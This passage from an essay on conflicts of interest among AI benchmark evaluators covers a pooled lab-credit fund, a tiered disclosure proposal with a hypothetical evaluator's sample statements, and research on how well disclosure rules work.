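Suppose four labs each contribute $250,000 in credits a year, a fortieth of the smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. Running 20 models once on the 500-task benchmark from the earlier example costs $5,000, or $1,250 per lab, so the fund could support 200 such benchmarks a year. Each grant would include credits from all four labs in the amounts the benchmark needs, so no lab's models would get extra runs.

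The fund could choose recipients at random from applicants who have published a test method and promise to publish their results. This would give new benchmarks a chance of support before they become popular, which they seldom have now. The fund could also hold testers' accounts in its own name, which would make it harder for labs to identify who sent a request, although unusual questions might still reveal some testers' identities.

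The labs could all withdraw after an embarrassing year, so the fund would need a reserve. Some people would spend the credits on their own businesses, so the fund would have to check samples of their work. It would also need cash, perhaps from a philanthropic funder, for open models that no contributing lab hosts. But the fund would cost much less to run than a system for licensing auditors, and it would replace the credits that now come directly from the labs under review, though it would not address early access or job offers.

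### A tiered proposal

The following proposal combines the rules and evidence above, and no organisation has adopted it. Evaluators would have more duties as more people rely on their work. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Evaluator | Publish | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who posts about a model | A few sentences in the post on what the lab gave, whether it could see or change the text, and other relevant ties, or a statement that there are none | Approval of the text by a lab; payment that depends on the verdict |
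| Someone who maintains a benchmark | A dated page on who paid for which runs, settings, early access, NDAs, who has seen the questions, employer, shares and job talks | Extra runs for a lab because it gave credits; NDAs that forbid bad results after release |
| A team with paid staff whose scores labs or buyers regularly use | The share of income from each lab; every private test of a model that is later released | Shares in ranked labs; investment from them; more than a quarter of income from any one lab |

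The third tier applies only to evaluators with paid staff because popularity alone would be an unfair test. Google can show a pelican in its marketing without asking Willison, and that shouldn't give him new duties. The limit of a quarter is a compromise between the 10 percent rule for American rating agencies, which many young companies couldn't meet, and no limit at all. No study shows that a quarter is the right limit. A new team could have three years to meet it, if it published its share in the meantime.

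Suppose an accountant named Ruth Keller runs a bookkeeping benchmark called Trial Balance in her spare time. Her review of a new model from Lab A could include this statement near the top:

> Lab A let me use this model for nine days before release and gave me $300 in credits to test it. I signed an NDA and agreed to an embargo, but nobody at Lab A saw this review or could change it. I own no shares in AI labs. My employer sells accounting software that runs on Lab B's models.

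The benchmark's website would have a longer version:

> I run Trial Balance alone. The runs cost $4,100 in 2026. Lab A covered $1,800 with credits, Lab B covered $800, and I paid $1,500. Every model gets three runs at the settings printed beside its score, whoever pays. I had early access to two of Lab A's models. My NDA lets me mention it and publish all my results after release. Lab C offered me a preview if it could approve my text, and I said no. No lab has the answer key, but labs can log the questions I send. My employer sells accounting software that runs on Lab B's models. I own no shares in AI labs. From March 3 to April 2, I talked to Lab B about a job, which I didn't take. I published no scores during that time, and a friend outside the industry has since repeated my February runs of Lab B's model. I last updated this page on December 1, 2026. Earlier versions are below.

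Lab A gave Keller the most credits, but her ties to Lab B are probably stronger. Her salary depends partly on software that uses Lab B's models, and she considered working there. The short statement therefore mentions her employer, even though the review is about Lab A.

Many evaluators couldn't disclose job talks without revealing to their current employer that they had been looking for another job. When they pause their scores during the talks, they could say only that they have a conflict of interest.

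### Burden, enforcement and false reassurance

Volunteers who started a benchmark to test models may reasonably complain that paperwork will drive some of them away. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark in their collection had only 10.7 percent of the documentation they looked for, and that people seldom adopt new forms and checklists. They designed their own format to be useful even when incomplete, and a disclosure page can work the same way.

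Keller's short statement would take a few minutes to write, and most of the long one would stay the same from month to month. Evaluators could also leave out gifts worth less than $25. The only reason to do so would be to save time. Gifts that small could still influence evaluators, since meals costing less than $20 on average were associated with more prescriptions of the promoted drugs.

Enforcement is a harder problem. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) examined more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that 96 percent of sponsored posts carried no disclosure, or 82 percent by its most cautious estimate. Advertising rules in many countries already covered these posts, so a voluntary code for hobbyists might do no better.

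Stricter disclosure rules can help but have side effects. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compared Instagram influencers in Germany, which had tightened its rules, with those in Spain. German influencers disclosed more but also posted 12 percent more sponsored content. According to Rotman School of Management's *When ad transparency backfires*, undisclosed advertising rose too.

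Warnings to individuals look more promising. *Regulatory warnings and endorsement disclosures on social media* analyses nearly 150,000 Instagram posts and finds that influencers disclosed more after the US Federal Trade Commission sent them notices, and that others in its jurisdiction who had received no notice also disclosed more. But the warned influencers got fewer likes and comments, so people who disclose may lose some of their audience to people who don't.

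Private enforcement would be much easier if labs published lists of their early testers. Suppose a lab names 40 testers, 31 of them publish reviews, and 24 of those mention their early access. Anyone could find the other seven in an afternoon and ask them to add a disclosure. Without the list, readers wouldn't know that the seven had anything to disclose. The lists wouldn't cover job talks, shares or private favours, so disclosing those would still depend on the evaluator's honesty.

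The last objection is that a good statement may make readers too confident. The blog experiments support this worry, and moral licensing could also make the evaluator less careful. Sah and Loewenstein found no significant sign of licensing among advisers who had chosen their conflict of interest, which is the more common situation for hobbyists. However, only 17 advisers in that comparison had both accepted and disclosed a conflict.

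For this reason the proposal has no badge or seal, and no one may use the word "independent" in place of the details. Evaluators should also refuse the ties that disclosure does least to address. Keller could go further by publishing the models' answers to a tenth of her questions and replacing those questions each year. A reader who doubted her scores for Lab B could then grade some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
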